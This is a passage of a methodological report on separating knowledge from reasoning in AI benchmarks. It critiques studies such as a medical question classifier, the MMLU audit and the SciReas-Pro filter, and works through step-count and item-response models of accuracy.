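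The difference can be large because each annotator helps to form the consensus. Suppose three people label items "knowledge" or "reasoning" by tossing coins, and settle disagreements by majority vote. Any two of them have a kappa of 0. Yet each one matches the majority 75% of the time, because a match only requires at least one of the other two to make the same choice. The kappa between an annotator and the consensus is then 0.5, even though the labels are meaningless. Researchers should therefore record every annotator's labels before any discussion and report how well those labels agree.

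### A classifier for medical questions

Researchers can train a model on one benchmark's labelled questions and then use it to label questions from other benchmarks. Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, using MedXpertQA's 2,450 text questions. They trained PubMedBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, to predict whether a question was labelled reasoning or knowledge (their name for MedXpertQA's "Understanding" label). They held back 100 questions for testing, half with each label.

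| Method | Agreement with MedXpertQA's labels |
|---|---|
| Classifier | 81% |
| A medical expert | 79% |
| Word count alone | 72% |

The classifier's labels also matched the expert's on 81% of these questions. The expert labelled another 100 questions from other benchmarks without seeing the classifier's labels, and the two matched on 85% of them.

According to the MedXpertQA paper, GPT-4o assigned the benchmark's labels with expert-written explanations in view, and experts reviewed a sample. The classifier therefore learned to imitate GPT-4o. Thapa and colleagues describe the labels as expert annotations and present the 79% as evidence that experts disagree about the boundary. But the 79% is the agreement between one expert and a language model, so it doesn't measure how often two experts would agree.

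The disagreement rates support the suspicion that reviewing is too lenient. MedXpertQA's reviewers rejected 28 of the 490 text labels they checked (5.7%), while the expert who independently labelled Thapa and colleagues' test questions disagreed with 21 of 100 labels. The samples differ, since about three-quarters of MedXpertQA's text questions are labelled Reasoning, compared with half of the test questions, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

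#### What happened on eleven benchmarks

Thapa and colleagues ran the classifier on 12,609 questions from 11 medical benchmarks, including MedXpertQA itself. The classifier labelled 32.8% of the questions as reasoning-heavy. They concluded that these benchmarks, which researchers often use to measure medical reasoning, mostly test knowledge.

The share of questions labelled as reasoning varied widely between benchmarks, so a different selection would have produced a very different average. The classifier put 97.7% of questions from MedBullets, a set of clinical cases, in the reasoning group, but only 8.5% of those from MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams.

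The classifier labelled 375 of 390 biology and health questions from GPQA as knowledge. It is unclear how GPQA could supply 390 such questions, since it has only 448 in total and also covers physics and chemistry. The result shouldn't settle the dispute over what GPQA measures, because the classifier learned from medical exams full of patient cases, and GPQA's questions look quite different. Also, in Li and colleagues' experiments, supplying the facts removed only about a fifth of two small models' failures on GPQA, which would be surprising if nearly all its questions tested recall.

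Models scored lower on the reasoning group. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model with 8 billion parameters, answered 56.9% of knowledge questions and 44.8% of reasoning questions correctly. Thapa and colleagues interpret such gaps as a weakness in reasoning, but the scores for individual benchmarks point to another cause:

| Benchmark | Share classed as reasoning | Score on knowledge | Score on reasoning |
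|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 8.5% | 58.2% | 63.6% |
| MedQA | 65.4% | 71.1% | 71.2% |
| MMLU-Pro, health and biology | 11.7% | 59.1% | 72.1% |
| NEJM questions | 45.4% | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| MedXpertQA | 68.3% | 14.9% | 16.6% |
| All eleven | 32.8% | 56.9% | 44.8% |

HuatuoGPT-o1 did slightly or clearly better on reasoning questions in each of these five benchmarks, which contain about 80% of the items. It also did better on reasoning questions in three others. It did worse on them in the remaining three, but each of those has 32 or fewer items in one of its groups.

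The overall gap arises because MedXpertQA supplies 40% of the reasoning questions but only 9% of the knowledge questions. All models do badly on MedXpertQA because its text questions have ten options and its builders kept the ones that leading models tended to fail. Without it, HuatuoGPT-o1 would score 61.1% on knowledge and 64.0% on reasoning. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a difference between two groups reverses when the data are divided. Mislabelled items also distort the 32.8% figure and the score gap, as a later section explains.

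Researchers who compare scores by label should do so within each benchmark first, because the number of answer options, the source of the questions and how the builders selected them can all affect difficulty, regardless of the knowledge or reasoning required.

#### Do the labels predict what helps?

Thapa and colleagues found that telling Llama-3.1-8B to write out its steps raised its score by 8.5 points on knowledge questions and 4.7 on reasoning questions. If the labels separated recall from inference, one would expect the reasoning questions to gain more. The mix of benchmarks doesn't explain the result, because on MedQA alone the gains were 18.7 points for knowledge and 8.1 for reasoning. Perhaps the steps mainly helped the model recall facts, as Calderon and colleagues found for questions about single facts. Alternatively, many of the knowledge questions may need more inference than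 their label implies.

Thapa and colleagues also tested how easily models could be misled by starting each answer with a tentative wrong guess. HuatuoGPT-o1 lost 12% of its correct answers on knowledge questions and 21% on reasoning questions. The larger loss may reflect difficulty in general, since the reasoning group includes far more of MedXpertQA's very hard questions, and a model is presumably easier to mislead when it is less sure of its answer.

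A training experiment provides a fairer comparison because it matched the questions for difficulty. Thapa and colleagues collected 7,627 hard questions that the classifier had given a high probability of needing reasoning (the reasoning set), and the same number of equally hard questions with a lower probability (the knowledge set). They trained copies of one model on each set. Before this training, the model scored 47.1% on reasoning questions. When the copies learned by imitating worked solutions, the score rose to 49.1% with the reasoning set and did not change with the knowledge set. When they learned by trial and error, with a reward for correct answers, the scores were 49.0% with the reasoning set and 48.7% with the knowledge set. The margin of error on such scores is about 1.5 points either way, so the type of question made at most a small difference.

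### What word count can predict

The classifier matches 81% of the labels, nine points more than the 72% matched by a rule that uses only a question's word count. With only 100 questions, chance could account for much of that difference. The improvement looks larger when the classifier is compared with calling every question "reasoning", which would match half of the labels in a balanced test.

The rule succeeds partly because length reflects a real difference between reasoning and knowledge questions. A question that requires the solver to weigh symptoms, test results and a patient's history has to state them, while a question such as "Which vitamin contains cobalt?" can be very short.

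Word count may also predict the labels partly because length helped to determine them. Zuo and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to consider "the amount of information provided in the question", along with the number and complexity of the reasoning steps. A labeller following this instruction will favour "Reasoning" for long questions, and a classifier trained on those labels will do the same.

Thapa and colleagues published some of the classifier's mistakes, and two of them look like the result of this habit. One question gives a diabetic woman's history, medication, vital signs and blood results, then asks which test screens for kidney damage. The expert labelled it as knowledge, since the answer is the standard test and most of the details are irrelevant, but the classifier labelled it as reasoning. The other question describes in a few short sentences a boy with bleeding gums and bleeding into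 his joints, whose uncles on both sides of the family have the same problem, and asks which clotting factor he lacks. The expert labelled it as reasoning, and the classifier labelled it as knowledge.

However, length can't fully explain the classifier's labels. According to Zuo and colleagues, PubMedQA items are longer on average than MedQA items, yet the classifier put only 4.2% of PubMedQA's questions in the reasoning group. PubMedQA asks about research findings and comes with abstracts. Either the classifier wasn't given the abstracts, or it had learned to recognise descriptions of patients as well as long texts.

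Either habit would cause labelling errors outside clinical exams. The inheritance question at the start of this report is under 50 words and describes no symptoms, so a labeller that relied on length or patient details would probably class it as a knowledge question.

Researchers can check for this before trusting a set of labels. They can compare questions of similar length to see whether the labels still agree with an expert's. They can also edit questions without changing what they demand, for example by adding a patient's age, blood pressure and medication to the vitamin question, or by cutting the irrelevant details from the kidney question. The labels should stay the same. If they change, the labeller is responding to how the question is written, and researchers need to fix the prompt or the training data before counting how many questions require reasoning.

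## Counting reasoning steps and relating them to error rates

A question labelled "reasoning" may take two inferences or twelve. Annotators can find out which by going through its solution line by line.

### Drawing the solution as a graph

Step annotation starts from the same document as a fact sheet, a reference solution with one inference per line. Beside each line, the annotator notes what it follows from. For the inheritance question, the result might look like this:

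| Line | Inference | Follows from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The woman's parents each carry one faulty copy | The question and the two rules |
| 2 | She is a carrier with probability 2/3 | Line 1, the question and the two rules |
| 3 | The man's parents each carry one faulty copy | The question and the two rules |
| 4 | He is a carrier with probability 2/3 | Line 3, the question and the two rules |
| 5 | Both are carriers with probability 4/9 | Lines 2 and 4 |
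| 6 | Two carriers have a sick child one time in four | The two rules |
| 7 | Their first child is healthy, so the probability that both are carriers falls to 3/8 | Lines 5 and 6, the question and the two rules |
| 8 | The second child will have the disease with probability 3/32 | Lines 6 and 7 and the two rules |

To turn the table into a graph, the annotator draws a node for every fact and every inference, with an arrow from each node to the inferences that use it. Three numbers are worth recording:

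- The number of background facts is 2 (the rules of inheritance).
- The number of inferences, or step count, is 8.
- The longest path is 5, because lines 1, 2, 5, 7 and 8 each depend on the one before.

An item can have a high step count but a short longest path. For example, a question made up of ten separate sums takes ten inferences, but its longest path is 1. The solver could make a mistake on any of the ten sums but never has to build on an earlier result.

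Lines 3 and 4 of the inheritance solution repeat for the man the inferences that lines 1 and 2 make for the woman. A solver who gets her probability wrong will probably make the same mistake with his, so the item has eight inferences but only about six separate chances for error.

Annotators will divide the same solution into different steps. One might split line 7 in two by first working out the 8/9 probability that the first child is healthy, which gives 9 inferences and a longest path of 6. This matters little if the same annotator splits every solution equally finely, because doubling the number of steps and raising the success rate per step from 95% to 97.5% predicts about the same accuracy. But if a chemist divides solutions more finely than a physicist does, chemistry will seem to demand more reasoning than it does.

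The count also describes the reference solution, which a particular solver may not follow step by step. For example, a genetic counsellor who remembers the 2/3 probability skips the first four lines.

This work is slow, as EntailmentBank's 20 minutes per school question suggests, but a language model can do it faster. *Synthetic Student Responses* (Hoyl, 2026) used Google's Gemini models to estimate how many steps each of several thousand school mathematics questions requires, and averaged repeated estimates. Averaging reduces random variation in the estimates but can't correct a consistent bias, so a person should still count the steps for a sample of questions.

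### Why trace length is a poor substitute

The length of a reasoning model's written trace is a convenient but unreliable measure of an item's step count, because the step count is fixed while the trace length changes from attempt to attempt. A model that doesn't know which vitamin contains cobalt may consider every vitamin in turn and write several pages about a question that requires no inference.

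In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) collected 16 traces per question from each of ten reasoning models, on 300 competition mathematics problems and all 198 GPQA Diamond questions. They compared only traces written for the same question, so any difference in length came from the attempt rather than the question. For most of the models, the shorter traces were more often correct.

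The share of reasoning steps in abandoned branches predicted errors better than the length of the trace did. To measure this share, Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned each trace into a graph and marked the branches that the tested model had abandoned. The larger the share, the more likely the answer was to be wrong. This relationship held for all ten models on both sets of questions, while the one between length and errors did not.

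Abandoned branches also seem to cause some of the errors. Feng and colleagues took 80 of DeepSeek-R1's incorrect mathematics traces, cut each one off after its last abandoned branch, and let the model continue from there. It reached the right answer 9.7% of the time, compared with 23.8% when they deleted the branch before letting the model continue.

A "failed" step in this study is one that the model abandoned, whether or not it was wrong. A trace that goes straight to a false conclusion therefore has no failed steps. The measure reflects how much difficulty the model had with an item, which can come from a missing fact as well as from a hard inference.

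Claude's graphs always compiled as valid diagrams, so the method is attractive for drafting graphs of reference solutions. However, a valid diagram can still contain an incorrect arrow.

### A simple model of accuracy and step count

Suppose that every step of a solution needs its own fact, which the solver knows with probability k, and an inference that succeeds with probability r. The solver gets through one step with probability kr. If the steps are independent and a single error spoils the answer, the probability of getting through n steps is

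closed-book accuracy = (kr)ⁿ

Supplying the facts sets k to 1, which leaves

accuracy with facts = rⁿ

With k = 0.90, r = 0.95 and four steps, closed-book accuracy is 0.855⁴, or 0.53. Accuracy with the facts is 0.95⁴, or 0.81.

Now compare this solver with one who has the two probabilities the other way round, knowing more facts but making more mistakes in inference.

| Steps | Both solvers, closed-book | With facts, k = 0.90 and r = 0.95 | With facts, k = 0.95 and r = 0.90 |
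|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.19 |

Their closed-book results are identical at every length, because the formula contains only the product kr. A rise in errors with step count therefore doesn't show that reasoning is the obstacle, since errors would rise in the same way for a solver that reasons perfectly but has gaps in its knowledge.

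The two solvers differ only when they have the facts. Taking logarithms turns the curves into straight lines:

- ln(closed-book accuracy) = n × (ln k + ln r)
- ln(accuracy with facts) = n × ln r

The slope of the second line gives r, and the difference between the slopes gives k. For the first solver in the table, the slopes are −0.157 and −0.051. The difference is about −0.105, so k is e⁻⁰·¹⁰⁵, or 0.90.

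The lines should also have an intercept to account for mistakes that don't depend on the number of steps, such as misreading the question. On multiple-choice items, accuracy needs to be corrected for guessing before the lines are fitted. Otherwise lucky guesses keep accuracy above 25% on the longest items, which flattens the closed-book line most and makes missing knowledge look less important than it is.

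The table also implies that an item's label can change with its number of steps, even when the solver is equally reliable at each step. Take the first solver and count an item as solved if accuracy is above one half. The solver manages a typical four-step item without the facts, so there is no failure to explain. An eight-step item is recall-bound, because supplying the facts raises accuracy from 0.29 to 0.66. A sixteen-step item is reasoning-bound, because accuracy rises only from 0.08 to 0.44. On long items, a label of "reasoning-bound" may therefore mean only that small risks of error at each step have added up.

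*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model to calculate the number of steps at which the chance of completing a task falls to a chosen level s. With a success rate of p per step, this limit is ln s / ln p. If s is one half, the first solver's limit is between four and five steps closed-book and between thirteen and fourteen with the facts. When p is already high, a small improvement raises the limit a great deal. For example, raising p from 99% to 99.9% raises the limit from about 69 steps to about 693.

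Real items can need more or fewer new facts than steps. If an item takes m facts and n inferences, closed-book accuracy becomes kᵐrⁿ. For the first solver, predicted accuracy is 0.54 on an eight-step item that rests on two facts, like the inheritance question, and 0.29 on one that rests on eight. A researcher can therefore in principle estimate k and r from closed-book results alone, provided the collection includes some items with many inferences and few facts and others with about equal numbers of each. If longer solutions always use more facts, the two effects can't be separated.

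### Are the steps independent?

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, regardless of how earlier steps turned out. Researchers can test this with puzzles whose number of steps they control exactly.

*How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) uses a task that requires no outside knowledge. A model sees a list of equalities between as many as 144 variables and must say whether two of the variables are equal. The depth of a question is the length of the shortest chain of equalities linking those two variables, so at depth 1 the list already contains the answer.

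DeepSeek-V3.2, answering without reasoning first, was wrong about 4.4% of the time at depth 1. If each link succeeds 95.6% of the time, the simple model predicts an error rate of 9% at depth 2 and 13% at depth 3. The actual rates were about 58% and 85%.

Part of the explanation must be that depth 1 involves no inference. Finding an equality on a list is a different task from joining two equalities, so success at the first doesn't predict success at the second well. But this doesn't explain the 85% error rate, since random guessing on a yes-or-no question would give 50%. The right answer is always "yes" if a chain exists, and the model was probably answering "no" whenever it couldn't find the equality on the list.

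The same bias would explain why the model's errors peaked when each variable appeared in about five equalities. At that density, a chain links nearly every pair of variables but only a few pairs appear on the list, so a model that answers "no" by default will be wrong almost every time. Zheng and colleagues attribute the peak to confusion caused by the tangle of connections, which may also play a part. Either way, fitting (kr)ⁿ to these figures wouldn't produce a meaningful r. A better design would ask questions with more than two possible answers, so that a habit of giving one of them distorts the results less.

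The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had an error rate below 1% even at depth 7, but its errors grew faster than they would with a constant error rate per link. They rose from about 0.04% at depth 3 to 0.78% at depth 7, where a constant rate would have produced about 0.09%.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) found a similar but milder departure from a constant error rate on longer puzzles. Models had to rearrange a row of up to 16 items by swapping neighbours. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that required 10 swaps. At a constant error rate per swap, it should have solved 0.78³, or 47%, of those that required 30, but it solved 34%. Guo and colleagues fit the results with an error rate per step that starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each further step.

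They also found that models were 2.9 times as likely to make an error right after an incorrect step (8.9%) as right after a correct one (3.1%). This doesn't explain why long chains fail so often, because if a single mistake spoils the answer, later mistakes make no difference. As Guo and colleagues point out, the chance of an error-free chain depends only on the error rate while all earlier steps are correct, and accuracy falls below the simple model's prediction because that rate rises with depth.

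Clustered errors do matter when estimating r by marking the steps of a trace. Counting every wrong step underestimates r, because one early mistake can cause several others. Counting steps only up to the first error is safer.

The ratio of 2.9 may partly reflect differences between puzzles. If some are harder than others, their steps go wrong more often throughout, and errors will tend to follow errors even if no error causes another. Mixing easy and hard items also makes accuracy fall more slowly with step count than the simple model predicts, whereas a rising error rate makes it fall faster. Suppose r is 0.99 for half the items and 0.80 for the rest. Average accuracy on one-step items is 0.895, from which the simple model predicts 0.41 on eight-step items. The true average is 0.55, because accuracy on the easy half is still 0.92. A curve that fits the formula may therefore contain both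 effects, cancelling each other out.

### When the solver has both the facts and the plan

In the swapping puzzles, a model must decide which swaps to make and keep track of the row as it makes them. Either task could cause its errors. Sinha and colleagues isolated the tracking by supplying everything else.

Each model received a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, it was given one word and had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. Since the dictionary supplied the knowledge and the given words supplied the plan, the model only had to carry out the plan.

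On the first turn, all but the two smallest models were nearly perfect. Yet even for Qwen3-32B, the best model tested this way, accuracy in keeping the total fell below 50% within 15 turns. If it had succeeded on 99% of turns, its accuracy would have stayed above 50% for 68 turns.

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns that the model could see. Even when that record was entirely correct, models did worse on turn 100 than on turn 1, which suggests that the length of the text alone lowers accuracy. The more errors they planted in the record, the worse the models did. Planted errors are unrelated to how hard the sums are, so this is better evidence than the ratio of 2.9 that one mistake makes the next more likely. Larger models were no less susceptible to the planted errors, but models that think before answering were largely unaffected.

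Thinking also let models do more in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't do four additions without it, while R1 did over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100 with it.

Sinha and colleagues argue that people often mistake failures of execution for an inability to reason. The supplied-facts test can lead to the same mistake, because a solver who has the facts can still choose the wrong step or carry out the right one badly. To separate these failures, the tester can add a third condition after the facts-only one, giving the solver both the facts and a plan. For the weak-acid question, the plan might be to write Ka in terms of one unknown, neglect that unknown beside 0.10, solve for it and take the logarithm. A student who fails with the facts alone but succeeds with the plan had trouble deciding what to do. If she fails even with the plan, she had trouble with the arithmetic or algebra. A plan would count as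 leakage on a fact sheet, so results obtained with one must be kept separate from those of the ordinary test.

The choice of aid depends on whether planning or execution is the obstacle. Guo and colleagues tested twelve models on swapping puzzles that required more than 20 swaps. The models solved 17–42% by themselves and 76–94% with a program that finds the solution. The program did both the planning and the execution, so we can't tell from that gap which was the obstacle. Telling the models how many swaps the best solution takes, which is only a small part of a plan, added 4 to 7 percentage points.

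### Regressing difficulty on the operations a solution needs

The simple model treats all inferences as equally hard. Educational testing has a longer tradition of estimating what each kind of operation contributes, and it starts from item response theory, a family of models that place solvers and items on one scale. In the simplest version, which Hoyl uses, the probability that a solver with ability θ answers an item of difficulty β correctly is

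P = e^(θ − β) / (1 + e^(θ − β))

A solver whose ability equals an item's difficulty answers it correctly half the time, and one whose ability is one unit higher does so 73% of the time. Researchers estimate ability and difficulty from a table of which solvers answered which items correctly. The difficulty estimate, β, shows how hard an item is but not why.

Gerhard Fischer's linear logistic test model, published in 1973, replaces the single β with a sum:

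β = c + q₁η₁ + q₂η₂ + …

Each q is the number of times the solution uses a certain operation, each η is the difficulty that one use of that operation adds, and c is a constant. The researcher takes the q's from the step annotation and estimates the η's from solvers' answers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each background fact adds 0.4 to a question's difficulty, each ordinary inference adds 0.2, and each revision of a probability in light of new evidence adds 1.5, while c is −2. The inheritance question uses two facts, seven ordinary inferences and one revision, so its difficulty is −2 + 0.8 + 1.4 + 1.5 = 1.7. A solver with an ability of 1.7 would get it right half the time. If the question didn't mention a healthy first child, no revision would be needed, the difficulty would fall to 0.2, and the same solver would get it right 82% of the time.

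Fischer's model can therefore use the η's, which describe the whole group of solvers, to identify which operations make a set of items hard. But it gives each solver a single ability score, θ, which limits what we can learn about an individual. A solver who knows all the facts but reasons poorly can have the same θ as one with the opposite profile, and the model then predicts the same results for both on every item.

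Combining the regression with the supplied-facts test addresses some of these problems. Once solvers have the facts, each required fact should add almost no difficulty, while each inference should add as much as before. If the inferences also become easier, the fact sheets probably give away some of the reasoning.

Hoyl's study indicates how well step counts and similar annotations can predict real difficulty. It used 251,851 answers from 1,875 students to 4,696 questions on a Chilean mathematics platform. A neural network predicted how students would answer 470 questions it hadn't seen in training, and Hoyl calculated each question's difficulty from those predictions. The predicted difficulties correlated with the real ones at 0.68 when the network used only the questions' wording and surface features, and at 0.78 when it also used Gemini's annotations. The step count was one of more than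 a dozen annotations, which also included the number of likely misconceptions and the plausibility of the wrong options, so its own contribution is unknown.

### Separate scales for separate demands

Another way to avoid a single ability score is to give each item and each solver several scores. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales that run from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge such as natural science, and two cover other sources of difficulty. A language model rated 16,108 items on every scale, using written descriptions and examples of each level.

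Volume, one of the two remaining scales, accounts for long items. Zhou and colleagues give the example of ten simple additions marked as a single question. Solvers will fail it more often than one addition because errors accumulate, but it requires no more skill in arithmetic. The extra additions therefore raise its Volume score but not its quantitative reasoning score. In the simple model, a higher Volume score corresponds to a larger n, and a higher quantitative reasoning score to a lower r.

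*Scales++* (2025), which uses the scales to select small but representative parts of benchmarks, lists sixteen scales and leaves out Volume. A rater using those sixteen cannot record that an item is long but easy at every step, and may raise its reasoning score instead.

Zhou and colleagues also tested 15 language models on the rated items to give each model an ability score on each scale. In their example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 faces an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail because the item demands 4 of the second ability, on which the system scores 2, and its surplus on the other three doesn't make up for this. In Fischer's model, by contrast, high ability can make up for the difficulty of any operation.

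Scores like these can predict a label before anyone writes a fact sheet. If an item requires more knowledge of natural science than a model has, but only logical reasoning that is well within its range, the item is likely to be recall-bound for that model. Zhou and colleagues report that a predictor built on the ratings predicted success on individual items better than predictors built on the text alone, especially for unfamiliar tasks. They also found that knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size, whereas models trained to reason at length did better on logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, understanding other minds. This pattern is expected if the scales separate knowledge from reasoning, but testing the predicted labels by supplying the facts would give more direct evidence.

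### An audit of MMLU

Researchers have recently used Fischer's approach to argue that MMLU mainly tests whether models can retrieve facts.

Paquin and Jain (2026) make this argument in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, using the answers of 1,000 open models to all 14,042 items. They first estimated each item's difficulty. These estimates are reliable, since those from two halves of the models correlated at 0.992.

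They then tried to predict difficulty from nine features that a program calculates from a question's wording. Two are meant to capture reasoning. To compute them, the program finds words that signal a logical operation, gives each a weight (1 for "and", 4 for a causal conditional), counts these words, and identifies their heaviest chain in the question's grammar. The other seven features measure sentence structure, rare words, names, concreteness, depth of meaning and negation.

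The nine features explained 3.6% of the variation in difficulty among the items used to fit the regression. On items held back from the fitting, they compare with other predictors as follows:

| Predictor | Variation in difficulty explained |
|---|---|
| Word count | 0.6% |
| Nine text features | 3.3% |
| Eight features of the answer options | 6.8% |
| Text encoder (a small language model that reads the question and options) | 12.7% |
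| Subject label alone | 13.5% |
| Text encoder and subject label | 16.0% |

None of these methods can predict most of the difficulty from the text. Paquin and Jain treat the encoder as the fair standard of comparison, and relative to it the nine features capture about a quarter of what is predictable. But knowing only which of the 57 subjects an item belongs to predicts difficulty slightly better than the encoder does.

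The unexplained difficulty could come from obscure facts or from reasoning that isn't visible in the wording, so weak prediction doesn't show that MMLU tests retrieval. In the inheritance question, the inference that people most often miss depends on the sentence "The couple's first child is healthy", which contains no logical connective. The chain of logical words is also a doubtful measure of step count. On a set of school arithmetic problems, its correlation with the number of calculation steps was only 0.155 after Paquin and Jain controlled for length, and on harder competition problems it didn't track human ratings of difficulty.

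Paquin and Jain base their main argument on comparing science and mathematics subjects, which they expect to demand more reasoning, with all the others. They acknowledge exceptions, such as College Biology in the first group and Formal Logic in the second. The features relate to difficulty differently in the two groups, but only one difference passed their strictest test. Items with a higher density of names were harder in science and mathematics, while names made no difference in other subjects. They suggest that names add constraints to a science problem and help recall in other subjects. This is possible, but they didn't test it. The chain of logical words had almost exactly the same effect in both groups, although one would expect this feature to differ if reasoning mattered mainly in science and mathematics.

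The models' abilities in the two groups of subjects correlated at 0.965. Paquin and Jain emphasise that this is below 1, and a statistical model with two abilities predicted unseen answers better than one with a single ability, but the two abilities still share about 93% of their variation. The range of model sizes, from 3.2 million to over 180 billion parameters, probably raises the correlation, because a very large model does better than a very small one at almost everything. A few models trained for reasoning, such as Qwen2-72B, were noticeably better at science and mathematics than at the other subjects.

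It is also unclear how much relying on the overall score matters in practice. Of the 50 best models overall, 11 (22%) were not among the 50 best in science and mathematics. But rankings based on the same number of randomly chosen subjects left out 22.4% of the overall top 50 on average, so the 22% figure is weak evidence about reasoning in particular.

In Paquin and Jain's first analysis, stronger models seemed to lose much more accuracy than weaker ones as the chain of logical words grew, with a correlation of −0.77 between ability and the effect of the chain. But simulated answers with no such difference built in gave a correlation of −0.90, because weak models were already close to the 25% expected from guessing and their accuracy had little room to fall. When Paquin and Jain included guessing in their statistical model, only a small difference remained. Comparing slopes with and without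 supplied facts could mislead in the same way, since closed-book accuracy is closer to the guessing level.

MMLU may well test mostly retrieval. Paquin and Jain cite an earlier finding that writing out steps greatly improves scores on MMLU-Pro but not on MMLU, which is at least consistent with this view. Their own figures don't settle the question. A more direct test would be to take a few hundred MMLU items, draw a solution graph and write a fact sheet for each, and run several models with and without the sheets. If retrieval is the main obstacle, the sheets should remove most failures, and the remaining errors should rise only slightly with the number of steps.

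## Checks that do not rely on supplied facts

Fact sheets take a long time to write, and a careless one gives away part of the reasoning. Some researchers have therefore looked for checks that supply no facts. They give a model more time to think, compare its gains on matched problems from different sciences, or alter a step in its solution. Others take measurements inside the model. These checks are practical to run on thousands of items, but their results are easy to misread.

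### More thinking time

Many reasoning models have a setting, often called reasoning effort, that limits how much they write before answering. Li and colleagues used it to pick out items that demand reasoning. They ran two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o4-mini, at low and high effort on every item in SciReas, their collection of 15,567 items from GPQA and nine other science benchmarks. They kept an item if at least one model got it wrong at low effort and right at high effort. The 1,260 items they kept, 8% of the total, make up SciReas-Pro.

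The argument for this filter is that a model has the same knowledge however long it thinks, so if it solves an item only when it thinks for longer, the item must be hard because of the reasoning it requires.

To test the argument, Li and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 each selected item with a wrong low-effort answer and a right high-effort one, and asked why the first had failed. GPT-4.1 blamed reasoning rather than missing knowledge 91% of the time. Human judges, who were authors of the study, did so for 90% of a sample of 80. (An appendix calls the 90% "human agreement", which might instead mean that they agreed with GPT-4.1 that often.)

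GPT-4.1's instructions were leading, because they described the items as "reasoning-intensive questions" and the source of the wrong answer as a "low-reasoning model". The 91% also needs to be compared with the share of errors GPT-4.1 attributes to reasoning on items outside SciReas-Pro. If that share were nearly as high, the filter would have achieved little. In a fairer check, GPT-4.1 saw pairs of items, one from SciReas-Pro and one from the rest of SciReas, without being told which was which. It picked the SciReas-Pro item as the more demanding 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

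Some items are also selected by luck, because each model made only one attempt at each setting. Suppose a model solves an item in half its attempts, however long it thinks. It will fail at low effort and succeed at high effort a quarter of the time. With two such models, the item has a 44% chance of being selected. A tester can estimate how often this happens by counting the items that change from right at low effort to wrong at high effort. If thinking had no effect, about as many items would change from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

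Results from GPT-5 partly address this worry. GPT-5 wasn't used in the selection, so lucky attempts by o3-mini and o4-mini can't explain its scores. It scored 3.0 percentage points higher at high effort than at low effort on SciReas, and 12.2 points higher on SciReas-Pro. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap grew from 0.35 points to 2.3. Extra thinking therefore helps other models too on at least some of the selected items.

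But a set of moderately difficult items would probably widen the gap even without the filter. SciReas contains many items that GPT-5 solves at both settings and others that it fails at both, which lowers the average gain. A better comparison would use items of similar difficulty that did not pass the filter.

Li and colleagues also report that other models agree with o3-mini about whether an item needs high effort on 72–94% of items, depending on the benchmark and the model. This is weak evidence if it counts items that neither model selected, as accuracy normally does, because two unrelated selections of 10% of the items would agree on 82% of all items.

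Running Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode off and then on, and using it as the selector instead, gives a very different set of 3,208 items. The gap between low and high effort also widened on these items, from 1.8 to 7.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4. Yet OpenAI's o3 scored higher on them at low effort (73.4%) than it did on SciReas as a whole (66.2%). Many items that Qwen could solve only by thinking at length were evidently easy for o3.

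The filter also favours questions that involve calculation. Of the 1,260 items in SciReas-Pro, 1,172 (93%) contain numbers, compared with 64% of the SciReas items that Li and colleagues sorted the same way. Some of the benefit of high effort may therefore come from more careful arithmetic rather than a better idea of how to solve the problem.

The biggest weakness is the assumption that a model can access the same knowledge at both settings. It stores the same facts at each, but it may recall more of them when it reasons for longer, as Calderon and colleagues found and the KRUX results also suggest. An item can therefore enter SciReas-Pro because the model needed longer reasoning to recall a fact.

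Supplying the facts at low effort, one condition in the two-by-two design, would identify these items. The filter could therefore sensibly be used to choose the 1,260 items, out of 15,567, that are most worth writing a fact sheet for.

### Matched problems from different sciences

In principle, the 144 matched pairs of problems in *IsoSci* can be used to diagnose a failure without a fact sheet. The two problems in each pair share a solution procedure of three to five steps. A solver who regularly succeeds on one can carry out that procedure, so if she fails on the other, she presumably lacks the facts it requires or can't recall them.

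This works only if the paired problems match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote partners for existing questions, and three language models rated whether the two problems in each pair used the same logic, required different knowledge, were similarly difficult and were both complete. About half of the 429 candidates passed. Two annotators with doctoral-level training then checked a sample of 50. Where the annotators agreed, they rejected about 6% of the pairs that the models had accepted.

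The published examples raise more doubt than that figure. One pairs the weak-acid question used above to illustrate fact sheets with a question about the pressure of a gas. *IsoSci* describes both as recalling a formula, substituting values and computing the result. That is accurate if the solver remembers the finished formula for pH, but a solver who has to derive it must do more reasoning for the acid question than for the gas question, which only requires rearranging a formula.

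In another pair, a liquid flows through a pipe whose diameter widens from 2 cm to 3 cm, and a gas diffuses through a membrane whose area grows from 4 cm² to 6 cm². The solver has to square the diameters in the pipe problem but can use the membrane areas directly.

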